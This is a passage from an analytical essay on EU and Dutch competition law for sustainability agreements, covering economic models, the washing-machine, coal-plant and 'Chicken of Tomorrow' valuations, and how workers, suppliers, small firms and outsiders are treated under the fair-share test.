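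The weak point is the assumption that buyers will pay for sustainability and know which firm provides it, which rules out most of what people mean by first-mover disadvantage. Schinkel and Spiegel relax it in an extension where one firm's investment also raises demand for its rival, as when shoppers hear that coffee has become greener but forget which brand changed. If this spillover is larger than γ/2, firms that agree on sustainability invest more than competitors do. With γ at 0.5, this happens when an improvement worth €1 to a firm's own buyers adds more than 25 cents to the value of the rival's product. Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* uses such spillovers to reconcile the opposing views in this debate. Spillovers are a plausible explanation for some industries, but a firm can often prevent them with a clear label.

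### If buyers follow one another

Some people will pay for a greener product only once they think most others buy it. Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2022), in *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences for Sustainability*, build this into a model of two firms, each of which can invest in switching to a sustainable version of its product. The two firms compete with each other for some buyers and, for the rest, with outside firms that sell only the ordinary version.

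The first firm to switch faces buyers who do not yet see the sustainable version as normal, while the second benefits from the change in attitudes that the first started. For a range of investment costs, two outcomes are therefore stable: both firms switch, or neither does. If the firms are allowed to talk to each other, they will choose the more profitable one.

They choose to switch if the share of buyers they contest with each other is below

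1 − 2K / (v + n)

where K is each firm's investment, v is the direct value of the sustainable version to a buyer minus its extra unit cost, and n is the strength of the social norm. Suppose that v + n is 50 cents and K is 15 cents for every buyer in the whole market. The limit is then 40%. Each firm can charge an extra 50 cents, net of the extra unit cost, where it competes with outsiders, but gains nothing where it competes with the other firm. It therefore needs at least 30% of all buyers to be in its own contest with outsiders, which leaves at most 40% for the two firms to fight over.

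Above the limit, the firms use the same talks to make sure neither switches. This is a problem for agreements that cover a whole industry, as many must to reduce pollution, because they leave few outsiders to take customers from.

A short agreement may be enough here, and in that respect the case for an agreement is stronger than in the first coffee game. Once both firms have switched and buyers expect it, neither firm wants to switch back.

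Inderst and colleagues support their assumption with data from the ACM's survey on the "Chicken of Tomorrow", in which 1,603 panel members chose between hypothetical chicken products. They were also told whether many or few consumers chose each product. People were willing to pay markedly less for the less sustainable chicken when they read that few others still bought it. But these were choices on a questionnaire, and people may care less about what others buy when they are alone in a supermarket.

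### If the benefit goes to everyone

In *Compensatory Public Good Provision by a Private Cartel*, Schinkel and Tóth (2019) consider what looks like the strongest case for an exemption. The benefit is a public good, such as cleaner air, that doesn't improve the product itself. A cartel may raise its price if it provides enough of the public good to compensate its buyers in full.

Schinkel and Tóth find that the cartel often cannot afford to compensate its buyers. The people who buy most of the product pay most of the price increase, and they often care least about the public good, so they are expensive to compensate. For example, vegetarians may care most about chicken welfare, but they don't buy chicken. Higher prices also drive some buyers away, which reduces the money available for compensation. And people who were already contributing, for example by installing solar panels, may do less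 once an industry acts for them.

The cartel also has the wrong incentive. If nobody contributes privately, the more its buyers value the public good, the less of it the cartel needs to supply to compensate them. An efficient supplier would provide more of the good when buyers value it more.

An agreement can compensate buyers for higher prices when they have similar tastes, but Schinkel and Tóth regard such cases as special. They argue that an authority would need so much information to recognise a genuine case that the government could provide the right amount of the public good itself. That conclusion is too strong for some industries. It fits carbon offsets, which a government can buy as easily as a cartel can, but it fits coffee less well because the roasters choose the beans. Schinkel and Tóth accept that a cartel can increase welfare if it is sufficiently better than others at producing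 the public good.

### What car patents show

The best large-scale evidence is from Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*. They compared the patents of 7,060 firms in the car sector in 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. Patents on electric or hydrogen propulsion and related technology such as batteries counted as clean, and patents on the combustion engine as dirty. They estimated how much environmental attitudes and competition had changed in each firm's markets, using data from 25 countries. They measured attitudes with surveys that asked people whether they would accept higher taxes or prices, or give up income, to protect the environment. They measured competition by firms' profit margins.

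Where attitudes became greener by one standard deviation, clean patents grew 16% more than dirty ones with average competition, and 20% more with competition one standard deviation above average. Greener attitudes and competition therefore reinforced each other, as one would expect if firms develop cleaner cars to avoid competing on price.

Competition had no clear effect by itself. The estimate was positive but shrank almost to zero when Aghion and colleagues added all their controls. They calculated that a realistic rise in both green attitudes and competition would increase clean patents as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide, but nearly all of that effect came from attitudes. Between the two periods, the clean share of patents rose by about 35 percentage points. The combined changes in prices, attitudes and competition explain 20 of those points. Higher fuel prices account for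 most of the 20, and stricter environmental policy accounts for nearly all the rest.

These results are evidence against the idea that competition generally holds back green innovation, but they do not show that competition produces such innovation where buyers are indifferent to the environment. The study also measures patents, not pollution, and in its model competition can increase emissions by making cars cheaper, so that people buy more of them. Most importantly for the law, Aghion and colleagues compared more and less competitive markets, not firms with and without a sustainability agreement.

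Research on corporate responsibility more broadly is less consistent. Schinkel and Tóth cite a study by Flammer, who found that companies engaged in more socially responsible activities after tariff cuts exposed them to foreign competition. Aghion and colleagues describe the findings as mixed.

### Testing agreements in the laboratory

*Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility* (Gomez Martinez, 2024) isolates the effect of coordination in a laboratory market where pairs of sellers chose between a "fair" good and an "unfair" one that harmed a third person. Some pairs could coordinate on which good to sell, but all had to compete on price. In the results first circulated in 2019, the chance to coordinate had no significant effect on the share of fair goods traded, and it did not raise average prices. Participants' concern for the third person predicted their behavior far better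 than whether they could coordinate.

In the laboratory, coordination did not solve the problem that supporters of exemptions describe, nor did it lead to the higher prices that opponents fear. But a laboratory session is short, and real competitors have years to learn how to turn permitted talks into collusion. *Price Competition and Cooperation on Sustainable Investments*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a further experiment that researchers at Purdue and Aberdeen designed to test part of this concern. Sellers first decide whether to invest in sustainability and then compete on price, so the experiment can show whether cooperating on investment weakens price competition.

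### Does the law deter cooperation?

Companies often say that competition law prevents useful projects. The law firm Linklaters commissioned a survey of over 500 sustainability professionals in the UK, the US, France, Germany and the Netherlands. According to its report, *I'm dreaming of a green 2024*, 82% considered collaboration with peers critical, and more respondents than in 2020 said that competition law was part of the reason they had not pursued a project.

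The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. Linklaters' *Competition Law remains a barrier to sustainability collaborations* reports that fear of breaking the rules and of litigation puts off 60% of respondents, but Linklaters' *Competition law and sustainability collaborations* gives 57%. edie's *Corporates cite litigation fears as reasons for poor uptake of ESG collaboration* reports that 60% had "paused or canceled" initiatives, a much stronger claim than being put off. The figure may also be biased, because Linklaters sells advice on competition law and sustainability staff have an incentive to blame the lawyers for projects that failed for other reasons.

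Responsible Investor's *US antitrust chilling effect yet to spread to corporates, survey suggests* reports from the same survey that US companies were no more likely to back out. If strict law were the main deterrent, one might expect more withdrawals in the US, where there is no exception like Article 101(3) and state officials have threatened climate alliances.

Some of the fear of competition law comes from misunderstanding it. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Examples of Where Fear of Competition Law Has Inhibited Vital Action* (2023) describes an agreement between suppliers and UK retailers to ensure that mackerel is fished sustainably. One firm thought that refusing other mackerel would be an illegal boycott, while the others considered the scheme lawful. Clearer guidance would solve this problem without changing the fair-share test. Companies are divided on the remedy. Scottish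 Legal News' *Businesses call for changes to competition rules to boost collaboration* reports an earlier poll of 200 sustainability leaders, in which 36% wanted an exemption and 32% wanted explicit guidance on what is lawful.

Even a reliable figure for abandoned projects would not establish first-mover disadvantage, because firms may want to collaborate on things they could do alone. The In House Lawyers Competition Law Association addressed the disadvantage more directly, telling the CMA that sustainability teams may struggle to persuade commercial colleagues to accept more ambitious targets than competitors have if doing so raises costs or loses profitable business in the short run. This plausibly explains how the disadvantage works inside a company, but it does not show how large the losses would be or whether they would last.

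### What would settle the matter

The models' results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about buyers. If buyers will pay for sustainability and can tell brands apart, a joint standard is likely to reduce firms' effort. If buyers follow one another, or credit the whole industry with one firm's improvement, an agreement may help. The car patent evidence fits the first case, but people choose cars more carefully than coffee, so the result may not apply to cheap goods.

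An authority could examine the claim that competition stops firms from acting alone by studying firms that have already done so. It would need their sales, prices and costs before and after the change, and the date each rival followed. A lasting loss of customers to cheaper rivals would support the claim, while a brief loss or a gain would count against it.

To find out whether agreements work, researchers would have to compare similar products with and without one. They could compare washing machines sold after the 1999 exemption with appliances that no agreement covered, allowing for changes in energy labels and electricity prices. Rejected agreements are just as useful, because researchers can see what firms do when they have to act alone. After the ACM turned down the "Chicken of Tomorrow", Dutch supermarkets improved their chicken individually. One case is not enough to establish how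 common that is, and authorities do not routinely check what firms do after a rejection.

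## Can the benefits be measured?

Full compensation and the broad test both require comparing an agreement's benefits with the price rise it causes, but some benefits, such as cleaner air and healthier chickens, have no market price. Authorities made this comparison in detail in three cases, one about washing machines and two from the Netherlands. In the Dutch cases, the result depended less on the monetary value assigned to each benefit than on which effects the authority counted.

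### CECED and the washing machines

In 1997, CECED, the European association of appliance makers, asked the Commission to clear its phase-out of the least efficient washing machines. According to the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), the Spanish text of the decision, upgrading a machine to energy class C would cost its maker between €6.30 and €60. (The year in the title seems to be a misprint, since EESC (2004), an EU advisory committee, dates the decision to January 2000.)

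The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they did laundry and what they paid for electricity. A buyer who paid €60 more and recovered it in 40 months would save €18 a year, or €216 over the average machine's 12-year life. Those savings are worth about €160 when discounted at 5% a year and €80 at 20%. Both amounts exceed the extra €60, so the choice of discount rate does not change the result.

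The Commission also valued the pollution that power stations would no longer cause. It expected the agreement to avoid 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2010, which it priced at €41 to €61 a tonne. It also counted 17,000 tonnes of avoided sulphur dioxide at €4,000 to €7,000 a tonne and 6,000 tonnes of avoided nitrogen oxides at €3,000 to €5,000 a tonne. The total is roughly €230 million to €360 million a year. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines.

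This ratio is less reliable than the payback time because it depends on how much electricity the agreement would save. CECED estimated 7.5 terawatt-hours a year once households had replaced all their machines, a fifth of what washing machines used in 1995. But the inefficient classes made up only 10–11% of sales in 1997. Even if they had used twice as much electricity as their replacements, dropping them would have saved about 10%.

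Some of the remaining saving would probably have happened anyway, since the average machine's consumption had already fallen by 40% between 1978 and 1994. But part of it may still be due to the agreement, because several makers had cut back on machines in the inefficient classes before the agreement took effect. The benefits were seven times the cost, so an error of this size would not have changed the Commission's conclusion, whereas the Dutch authority had no such margin for error.

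### The Dutch coal plants

In 2013, Dutch electricity producers planned to close five 1980s coal plants early as part of the National Energy Agreement. The plants provided about 10% of the country's generating capacity, and without them more expensive plants would have to run more often. Seebregts (2013), of the energy research centre ECN, modelled the effects for the competition authority ACM in *Effecten van versneld sluiten van de vijf oudste kolencentrales*. According to ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen*, wholesale prices would rise by an average of 0.9% from 2016 to 2021, costing electricity users about €75 million a year.

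The ACM valued the reduction in air pollution with shadow prices, which economists assign to things that nobody buys or sells.

| Pollutant | Yearly reduction (million kg) | Shadow price per kg | Yearly value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 | €9.40 | 14.1 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 | €5.40 | 10.8 |
| Fine particles | 0.1 | €44.30 | 4.4 |

The total is about €30 million, or 40% of the cost. For fine particles, the ACM used the damage cost, an estimate of the harm a kilogram does to people's health and life expectancy. For the two gases, it used the prevention cost, which is what the Netherlands would have to spend to remove a kilogram in some other way. It chose this measure because national ceilings applied to both gases, so a cut at the coal plants would let the country skip another measure to reduce them. Most of the €30 million was therefore money saved on other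 pollution controls.

The closures would also have cut the plants' carbon dioxide emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year. The ACM gave this almost no weight because the EU's emissions trading system fixes the total number of permits, so other companies could use the ones the plants no longer needed. Those companies would spend less on cutting their own emissions, but the savings would be spread across all the countries in the system, and little would reach Dutch electricity users.

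The treatment of carbon dioxide decided the case. The agreement would have broken even with each tonne valued at just under €10. At the prices the Commission had used for washing machines, the climate benefit alone would have been worth €193 million to €287 million a year. At the market price of a permit, around €5 in 2013, it would have been worth about €24 million, and the agreement would still have failed.

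The electricity producers' association argued that lower demand for permits could lead the EU to issue fewer of them later. The ACM considered this too uncertain to count. In 2018 the EU adopted rules to cancel some surplus permits, so an authority repeating the calculation today would have to estimate how much of the emissions cut would not be offset by emissions elsewhere.

The association also wanted credit for investments in offshore wind, which its members had made conditional on the closures. The ACM found no direct causal link between the investments and the closures. In any case, the association's consultants estimated that the investments would save €18 million a year in renewable energy subsidies, not enough to close the €45 million gap.

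Many critics thought the ACM had counted too little of the benefit. Don, a member of the ACM's board, replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that its analysis was not a full social cost-benefit analysis. The ACM had asked only whether the benefits compensated electricity buyers, and took no position on whether closing the plants was good for society. Under that approach, most of the climate benefit would not have counted even without the cap, because it would have gone to people outside the Netherlands.

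### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013, Dutch poultry producers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed that from 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a new minimum standard. These supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought. The birds would be of a slower-growing breed, live for 45 days instead of 40, and be kept 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would also have straw or grain to peck at and six unbroken hours of darkness. Farmers would emit less ammonia and fine dust, use fewer antibiotics and buy certified soya. The supermarkets did not agree on prices and could still sell chicken of a higher standard.

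In *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’*, Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014) estimated the costs and benefits for the ACM. Their cost figure came from the agricultural economist Peter van Horne, who had calculated an increase of 22.2 cents per kilo of live chicken. Breast fillet makes up 16% of a live bird's weight, and the calculation assigned the whole increase to fillet sold in supermarkets, which had a 95% share of the fillet market. Dividing 22.2 cents by 0.16 and then by 0.95 gives €1.46 per kilo of fillet.

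To value animal welfare, they ran a choice experiment, in which people choose between products that differ in several ways, including price. In a simplified example from Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?*, a shopper who prefers better-treated chicken at €10 a kilo to ordinary chicken at €8 must value the improvement at €2 or more. In the actual survey, each participant answered 15 such questions and could also choose to buy no chicken.

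The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a product, and how much a higher price lowered it. Willingness to pay for a feature is the ratio of the two effects. Access to the outdoors had a coefficient of 0.625 and each extra euro a coefficient of −0.284, so outdoor access was worth 0.625 / 0.284 = €2.20 per 500 grams. By the same method, an extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents, and one fewer bird per square metre 11.2 cents. The plan offered five extra days and two fewer birds per square metre, together worth 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents a kilo.

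Lower emissions of ammonia and fine dust added 14 cents, again at shadow prices. Lower antibiotic use added nothing, because poultry farmers had already reduced it below the plan's target. The benefits totalled 82 cents a kilo against a cost of €1.46, and in January 2015 the ACM announced that the plan did not qualify for an exemption.

Mulder and colleagues checked the result by analysing the choices without the option of buying no chicken. They also asked people directly for the most they would pay, a method called contingent valuation.

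| Method (all figures in € per kilo of fillet) | Welfare benefit | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice experiment, including "no chicken" | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| Choice experiment, forced choice | 0.92 | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| Direct question, all answers | 0.25 | 0.39 | −1.07 |
| Direct question, leaving out answers of zero | 0.77 | 0.91 | −0.55 |

The highest welfare figure is nearly four times the lowest, but the plan fails the test whichever figure is used. Two assumptions that are not part of the survey technique could have changed the result.

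One was to charge the whole cost to fillet. Van Horne objected to this, according to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*. He said he had calculated the extra cost to supermarkets, which might not pass it all on, and that other chicken products should bear part of it. If fillet had carried half of the cost and half of the environmental benefit, its buyers would have paid 73 cents for benefits worth 75 cents. But fillet made up 58% by weight of the fresh chicken supermarkets sold in 2014, and it costs more per kilo than legs or wings. It would probably have carried more than half, and the plan would then have narrowly failed.

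The other assumption concerned social norms. People would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for chicken that many others also bought. The researchers added this amount to both the old chicken and the new one, because each would be the standard product in its time, so it cancelled out of the comparison. But some shoppers may care what others buy only because one person's purchase does little to help chickens. They would place the extra value on the better chicken alone, and counting it that way would raise the benefits to €2.32 a kilo, well above the cost. The ACM's model estimated a single average effect for all kinds of chicken, so it cannot show which interpretation is right.

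The calculation also omitted some benefits. For example, it counted the higher price of certified soya as a cost but put no value on the environmental gains from growing it.

### What people state and what they pay

People in the survey said they would pay almost €12 a kilo extra for chicken with one star from Beter Leven, an animal welfare label run by the Dutch animal protection society. That figure is hard to believe, because supermarkets charged about €3 a kilo extra, and chicken with that label or an organic one still made up only 11% of fresh chicken sales in 2014. The ACM concluded that shops were failing to explain the benefits to customers.

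That may be part of the reason, but people also tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, which economists call hypothetical bias. Mulder and colleagues tried to reduce it by reminding people of their budget at every question. They assumed that any remaining bias would be systematic, so the difference between two kinds of chicken would still be accurate. That is true if people add the same amount to every product, but if they overstate in proportion to what they would really pay, the difference is overstated too. This error would have favoured the plan, so correcting it would only strengthen the ACM's conclusion.

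People may also answer surveys as citizens but shop as consumers. NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reports that 65% of the Dutch supported the agreement in a poll that an environmental group commissioned after the ACM's ruling. Respondents pay nothing to support an agreement in a poll, but they may still be sincere. Someone can reasonably want a rule that binds everyone and still buy cheap chicken while no such rule exists. Zomer, Benning and colleagues, who include researchers from the ACM study, found that concern for animal welfare is reflected only to a limited extent in demand for chicken.

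Willingness to pay also depends on what people have just read. Lusk (2018) found that consumers generally gave slow growth less weight than other labels on chicken, except after reading information in its favour. Only 1.2% of respondents said they had ever bought slow-growth chicken, so most were valuing something unfamiliar.

In a separate study of cage-free eggs, Lusk (2018) found that information raised average willingness to pay, but that the median fell when the information included graphics. A few people became willing to pay much more, while the typical person would pay less. An agreement could therefore pass a test based on the average even if most buyers were worse off.

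### What supermarkets did without the agreement

ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) compared the plan with the chicken then on sale at chains with 97% of the market. The chains had replaced ordinary fresh chicken with slower-growing breeds, mostly in 2016 and 2017. Their minimum standards allowed 13.5 to 17 birds per square metre, compared with 19 under the plan. Where the ACM could find the birds' lifespan, it was 45 to 49 days. Chicken with a Beter Leven or organic label rose from 11% of fresh chicken sales in 2014 to 21% in 2018, then fell to 19% in 2019.

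This is good evidence that the agreement was not indispensable, though the ACM was cautious about drawing that conclusion. Progress might have been faster if the ACM had approved the plan, and the supermarkets may have kept to its spirit despite the ruling. The improvement was also limited to chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets. About two-thirds of the chickens raised in the Netherlands were still fast-growing birds for export or catering.

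The follow-up is weaker evidence of how much consumers value welfare. The ACM pointed out that people now paid more for better chicken than the plan would have cost them. That is true of those who bought labelled fillet, since a one-star label added €2.36 a kilo to the price in 2019. But about four-fifths of the fresh chicken sold had no such label, and most supermarkets no longer sold the cheaper, fast-growing kind. Buyers of unlabelled chicken had lost the same choice that the agreement would have taken away, so their purchases do not show that they thought the improvement was worth the price.

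Supermarkets later raised the minimum further. Ingredients Network's *Dutch supermarkets will sell only free-range chicken in 2023* reports that Albert Heijn was the first chain to make one star its minimum for fresh chicken, and that all the others followed. The one-star standard allows up to 12 birds per square metre and a life of 56 days, which is far better than the agreement would have required.

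### Which benefits have a reliable price

Savings on a buyer's own bills are the easiest benefit to measure, because electricity has a market price and engineers can test how much a machine uses. Local air pollution is harder to value, but authorities can use standard prices per kilogram of pollutant. Those prices depend on the method. When Mulder and colleagues valued fine dust by the cost of preventing it instead of the cost of the damage it does, the environmental benefit of the chicken plan fell from 14 cents to 6 cents per kilogram of chicken.

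The price of carbon dioxide varies much more, partly because of discounting. A tonne emitted today does harm for a century or longer. Damage worth €100 in a hundred years is worth €37 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only 76 cents at 5%. The discount rate hardly mattered for washing machines because the savings arrived within 12 years. Economists disagree about the right rate for climate damage, and more data will not settle the disagreement because it is partly ethical.

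Of the benefits in these cases, animal welfare has the least reliable monetary value. Surveys can show which improvements people care about most, but the euro amounts they produce are much less certain. The Dutch respondents clearly valued outdoor access and reliable stunning at slaughter above a few extra days of life.

An authority can often avoid relying on a single figure by calculating how much a benefit would have to be worth for the agreement to pass. For the chicken plan, animal welfare had to be worth €1.32 a kilo, more than any of the four survey methods produced. For the coal plants, carbon dioxide had to be worth about €10 a tonne, more than the price of a permit but far less than the Commission's estimate of the damage. The chicken plan therefore failed whichever survey method the ACM trusted, while the coal agreement's result depended on how the authority treated carbon dioxide.

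## Who is left out of a test built on consumers?

Under the fair-share condition, an authority compares what consumers gain and lose. An agreement may also affect employees, suppliers, smaller rivals and people abroad, but their gains and losses count only if consumers care about them. Other parts of competition law cover some of these harms, and labour or trade law covers others, but a few fall outside all of these laws.

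### Workers

Employers compete for staff as well as for customers. In a wage-fixing agreement, they decide together what to pay. In a no-poach agreement, they promise not to hire each other's employees, or not to approach them.

Suppose the hotels in a resort agree to cut cleaners' pay from €16 to €14 an hour. Even at the lower rate, more people want the work than there are jobs, so no hotel runs short of staff. A cleaner does two rooms an hour, which means each room costs €1 less to clean. The hotels still compete for guests, so they take 60 cents off the price of a night and keep 40 cents. A comparison that covered only guests would show a benefit and no harm.

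Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz (2024), in *Antitrust in Labour Markets*, expect such agreements to raise prices instead. All three work for the European Commission, though the brief does not represent the Commission's official position. In the standard model they use, employers can push pay down only by hiring fewer people. Hotels with fewer cleaners have fewer rooms to let, so guests pay more. A consumer test would catch that agreement, but it would miss the one in the resort, where the hotels could cut pay without losing staff.

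The hotels in the resort would still be breaking the law. Aresu and colleagues classify wage fixing as price fixing by buyers, and no-poach agreements as sharing out a source of supply. Both are generally restrictions by object, so an authority does not have to prove that anyone's pay fell. The guests' 60 cents would not earn the hotels an exemption either, because the Commission does not count savings that come merely from using market power, and it generally considers benefits only in the market where the harm occurs.

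No-poach agreements lower pay in a less visible way. If rival firms have agreed not to call an engineer, the engineer has no outside offer to use when asking for a raise. Employees usually do not know about the agreement, so they cannot demand anything in return. Employers can argue that they will train people only if competitors cannot hire them away. Aresu and colleagues consider the net benefit uncertain, because employees who cannot easily move have less reason to improve their general skills. Employers can also protect themselves in ways their staff can see and negotiate over, such as confidentiality agreements or a duty to repay training costs.

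On 2 June 2025, the Commission fined companies for a no-poach agreement for the first time. The companies were Delivery Hero, a German food delivery company, and its Spanish competitor Glovo, in which Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in July 2018. According to Debevoise's *First Ever European Commission Fine for No-Poach Cartel* (2025), the two colluded for four years by agreeing not to poach each other's employees, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. Both admitted this and settled. The Brussels Times' *Commission to fine two meal delivery companies for cartel behaviour* gives the fines as €223.3 million for Delivery Hero and €105.7 million for Glovo. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission opened the case on its own initiative, using information from national authorities and its whistleblowing tool.

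In November 2026, the Commission fined the fragrance makers Firmenich, Givaudan and IFF €471.9 million. They had mainly exchanged information about prices and their dealings with Unilever, but EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026) reports that they also agreed not to actively recruit each other's staff on the Unilever account. Both no-poach agreements were part of cartels that also threatened customers, so neither case shows how vigorously the Commission would pursue an agreement that harmed only workers.

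The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a standalone no-poach agreement in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026). In April 2020, Portuguese football clubs announced that they would not hire players who ended their contracts because of the pandemic. The Court called this a manifest restriction of competition, but left a Portuguese court to decide whether it was a restriction by object. If it was not, the clubs may be able to justify it by the public interest in finishing the season properly, provided it was suitable, necessary and proportionate. Ashurst points out that this defence is unavailable for restrictions by object. The defence has no fair-share condition, so the clubs would not have to show that either spectators or players were better off.

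The larger gap concerns agreements that harm workers without restricting competition for their labour. If manufacturers agree to stop using a polluting material, the people who make it may lose their jobs. Those losses do not fall on the product's buyers, so they do not count under the fair-share condition and are left to redundancy pay and unemployment insurance.

### Banana growers and dairy farmers

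A supplier with few possible customers is in much the same position as an employee with few possible employers. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, identified a problem with dairy farmers' contracts in its *Sachstand im Verfahren zu Lieferbedingungen für Rohmilch* (2017). The contracts combined long terms with a duty to deliver their milk to the dairy. A farmer bound this way cannot quickly switch to a dairy that pays more. If dairies take advantage of this to pay less, farmers may eventually produce less and milk may become more expensive. But farmers who already own the cows may keep milking them at a loss, so shoppers may not notice any effect for years.

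Some agreements are meant to increase what suppliers are paid. The Bundeskartellamt announced its views on two of them within a week in January 2022.

The Bundeskartellamt had no objection to a plan by German food retailers to promote living wages on banana farms. According to its *Achieving sustainability in a competitive environment*, the retailers would agree on voluntary wage standards for their own-brand bananas, develop ways to monitor pay, and gradually sell more fruit that met the standards. They would not exchange information on purchase prices, other costs, volumes or margins, and they would not impose a minimum price or surcharge at any stage.

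The dairy farmers' project, Agrardialog Milch, would have added a surcharge to the price of raw milk. Standard surcharges would have been based on average production costs across the sector, and binding contract clauses would have applied them to farmers, dairies and retailers. The Bundeskartellamt's *Surcharges without improved sustainability in the milk sector* objects mainly that prices would have risen across the industry, leaving shoppers unable to switch to a cheaper retailer, and that the plan contained no criteria for producing milk more sustainably. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said that an economic interest in higher incomes could not by itself justify an exemption.

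Both plans were meant to help people who earned too little, but the authority judged them by their effect on competition, not by how badly those people needed the money. It accepted the banana plan because competition remained and rejected the milk plan because the surcharge would have removed competition on part of the price. This approach protects shoppers, but it favours plans that guarantee suppliers less. A banana grower can benefit from the retailers' commitment only if a retailer buys the fruit at a price that covers the higher wages.

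Two months later, however, the authority tolerated a binding surcharge to pay dairy farmers for better animal welfare, as the Bundeskartellamt's *Increasing animal welfare in milk production* (2022) explains. The farmers had to provide something in return for the money, and the programme had a label so that shoppers could recognise what they were paying for. The authority's approval covered only a first phase until 2024. It had also tolerated a standard premium of €5.28 per pig under an older animal welfare scheme, but only for a transitional period because the project was pioneering.

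### Small firms and costly standards

A common standard can exclude small firms even if it applies equally to every firm. Suppose snack makers agree on a standard that requires laboratory tests and an audit costing each firm €100,000 a year. A company that sells 50 million packs pays 0.2 cents a pack, while one that sells 500,000 pays 20 cents. Large companies may prefer an expensive audit to a cheap one, since it adds little to their cost per pack and may drive smaller competitors out of the market.

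The soft safe harbour gives small producers some protection because it covers only voluntary standards. But if every supermarket stocks only labelled snacks, a small producer that refuses the label cannot sell to any of them, even though the standard is voluntary.

The European Commission comes close to this problem in an invented case about fat in processed food. Manufacturers with 70% of sales recommend maximum fat levels, and a national advertising campaign supports the recommendation. The Commission expects the publicity to lead all manufacturers to follow it, although it is voluntary. It still finds that the recommendation is unlikely to restrict competition, because the manufacturers continue to compete on price, taste and much else. It considers the customers who lose the choice of fattier food, but not what new recipes would cost a small manufacturer.

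If a standard does restrict competition, the indispensability condition protects small firms to the extent that a cheaper version would work equally well. The Commission notes that many sustainability standards set a goal and let each firm choose how to reach it. If the snack makers could get the same result with a €5,000 spot check, they could not justify the €100,000 audit. If only the full audit would catch cheating, the small firm would still have to pay 20 cents a pack.

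The ban on eliminating competition helps small firms even less, because it protects competition, not individual competitors. An agreement can satisfy it if five large snack makers still compete hard on price after fifty small ones have closed. The Commission also accepts that firms may eliminate competition for a limited time if this has no effect on competition afterwards. A small firm has a better argument here, because a company that closes during a two-year agreement may not reopen when it ends.

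A producer that can survive only by polluting has no strong claim to remain in business. Exclusion is worrying when a small firm already meets the environmental goal but cannot afford to prove it, because the environment gains nothing if that firm leaves the market. Unlike a farm worker abroad, though, the firm probably knows about the standard and can complain to an authority or go to court.

### People who never buy the product

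Cotton growers abroad, people not yet born and farmed chickens are not customers, so benefits to them count only as non-use value, to the extent that today's buyers would pay for those benefits.

Valuing a benefit by what shoppers would pay for it can produce odd results. Suppose an agreement raises the incomes of 10,000 growers by €100 a year each, or €1 million. If 5 million shoppers would each pay 10 cents for this, it counts as a benefit of €500,000. If a documentary about the growers raises that amount to 30 cents, the benefit counts as €1.5 million, although the growers receive the same income as before. The valuation measures shoppers' concern, which depends on their own incomes and on what they have recently heard about the growers.

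Future generations have the further disadvantage that most of today's buyers will not live to share the benefits with them. If an agreement cleans the air next year, the share of the improvement that buyers enjoy counts as a collective benefit, but they gain almost nothing personally from preventing damage a century from now, so firms have to rely on buyers' generosity. Animals depend entirely on that generosity, except where an agreement also improves the quality of the food.

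Some agreements can help outsiders without needing the exception. In the Commission's clothing example, a label raises textile workers' wages by an average of 20%. Wages make up about 30% of the local cost of producing a cotton shirt, so the factory price rises by at most 6%, or 30 cents on a shirt that leaves the factory at €5. Western brands and shops add a margin of 200–300%, so the shirt sells for €15 to €20 and the increase is 1.5–2% of that price. The Commission thinks competition and higher productivity may offset even this. It finds no appreciable harm to customers, so it does not have to decide what the wage increase is worth.

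This reasoning works where wages are a small part of the retail price. It is less helpful to farmers whose product reaches the shop almost unchanged, because an increase in their income is a larger part of what the shopper pays.

### The case for a single beneficiary

A test that counts only benefits to consumers is easier to predict. Firms have to judge their own agreements, and they can estimate a price rise and a saving on electricity bills more easily than they can weigh a shopper's loss against a farmer's gain. Such a test also gives cartels fewer excuses. Almost any price increase helps some employees or suppliers, and if their gains could justify it, the dairy farmers would have had a good case for their surcharge.

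On this view, other laws should protect everyone else. Minimum wages and collective bargaining protect employees, and import rules can exclude goods made with forced labour. Germany's law on due diligence in supply chains, which came into force in 2023, was part of the background to the banana initiative.

The rule that benefits should arise in the market where the harm occurs protects workers as well as consumers. It prevents hotels from justifying an agreement to lower wages by pointing to cheaper rooms. If supporters of living wages want growers' gains to offset shoppers' losses, they need to explain why employers could not use customers' gains to offset workers' losses.

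National labour law stops at the border, so a German minimum wage does not apply on a plantation in Ecuador. The Commission's exception for binding treaties covers only sufficiently precise rules, and a right to a decent living lacks the precision of a ban on child labour. Nor can anyone sue under an employment contract on behalf of people who are not yet born.

The narrow test is also less predictable than it can seem. It is predictable when the benefit is a lower electricity bill, but measuring benefits to outsiders depends on surveys, whose results can vary as widely as they did in the Dutch chicken study.

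### Counting workers and citizens

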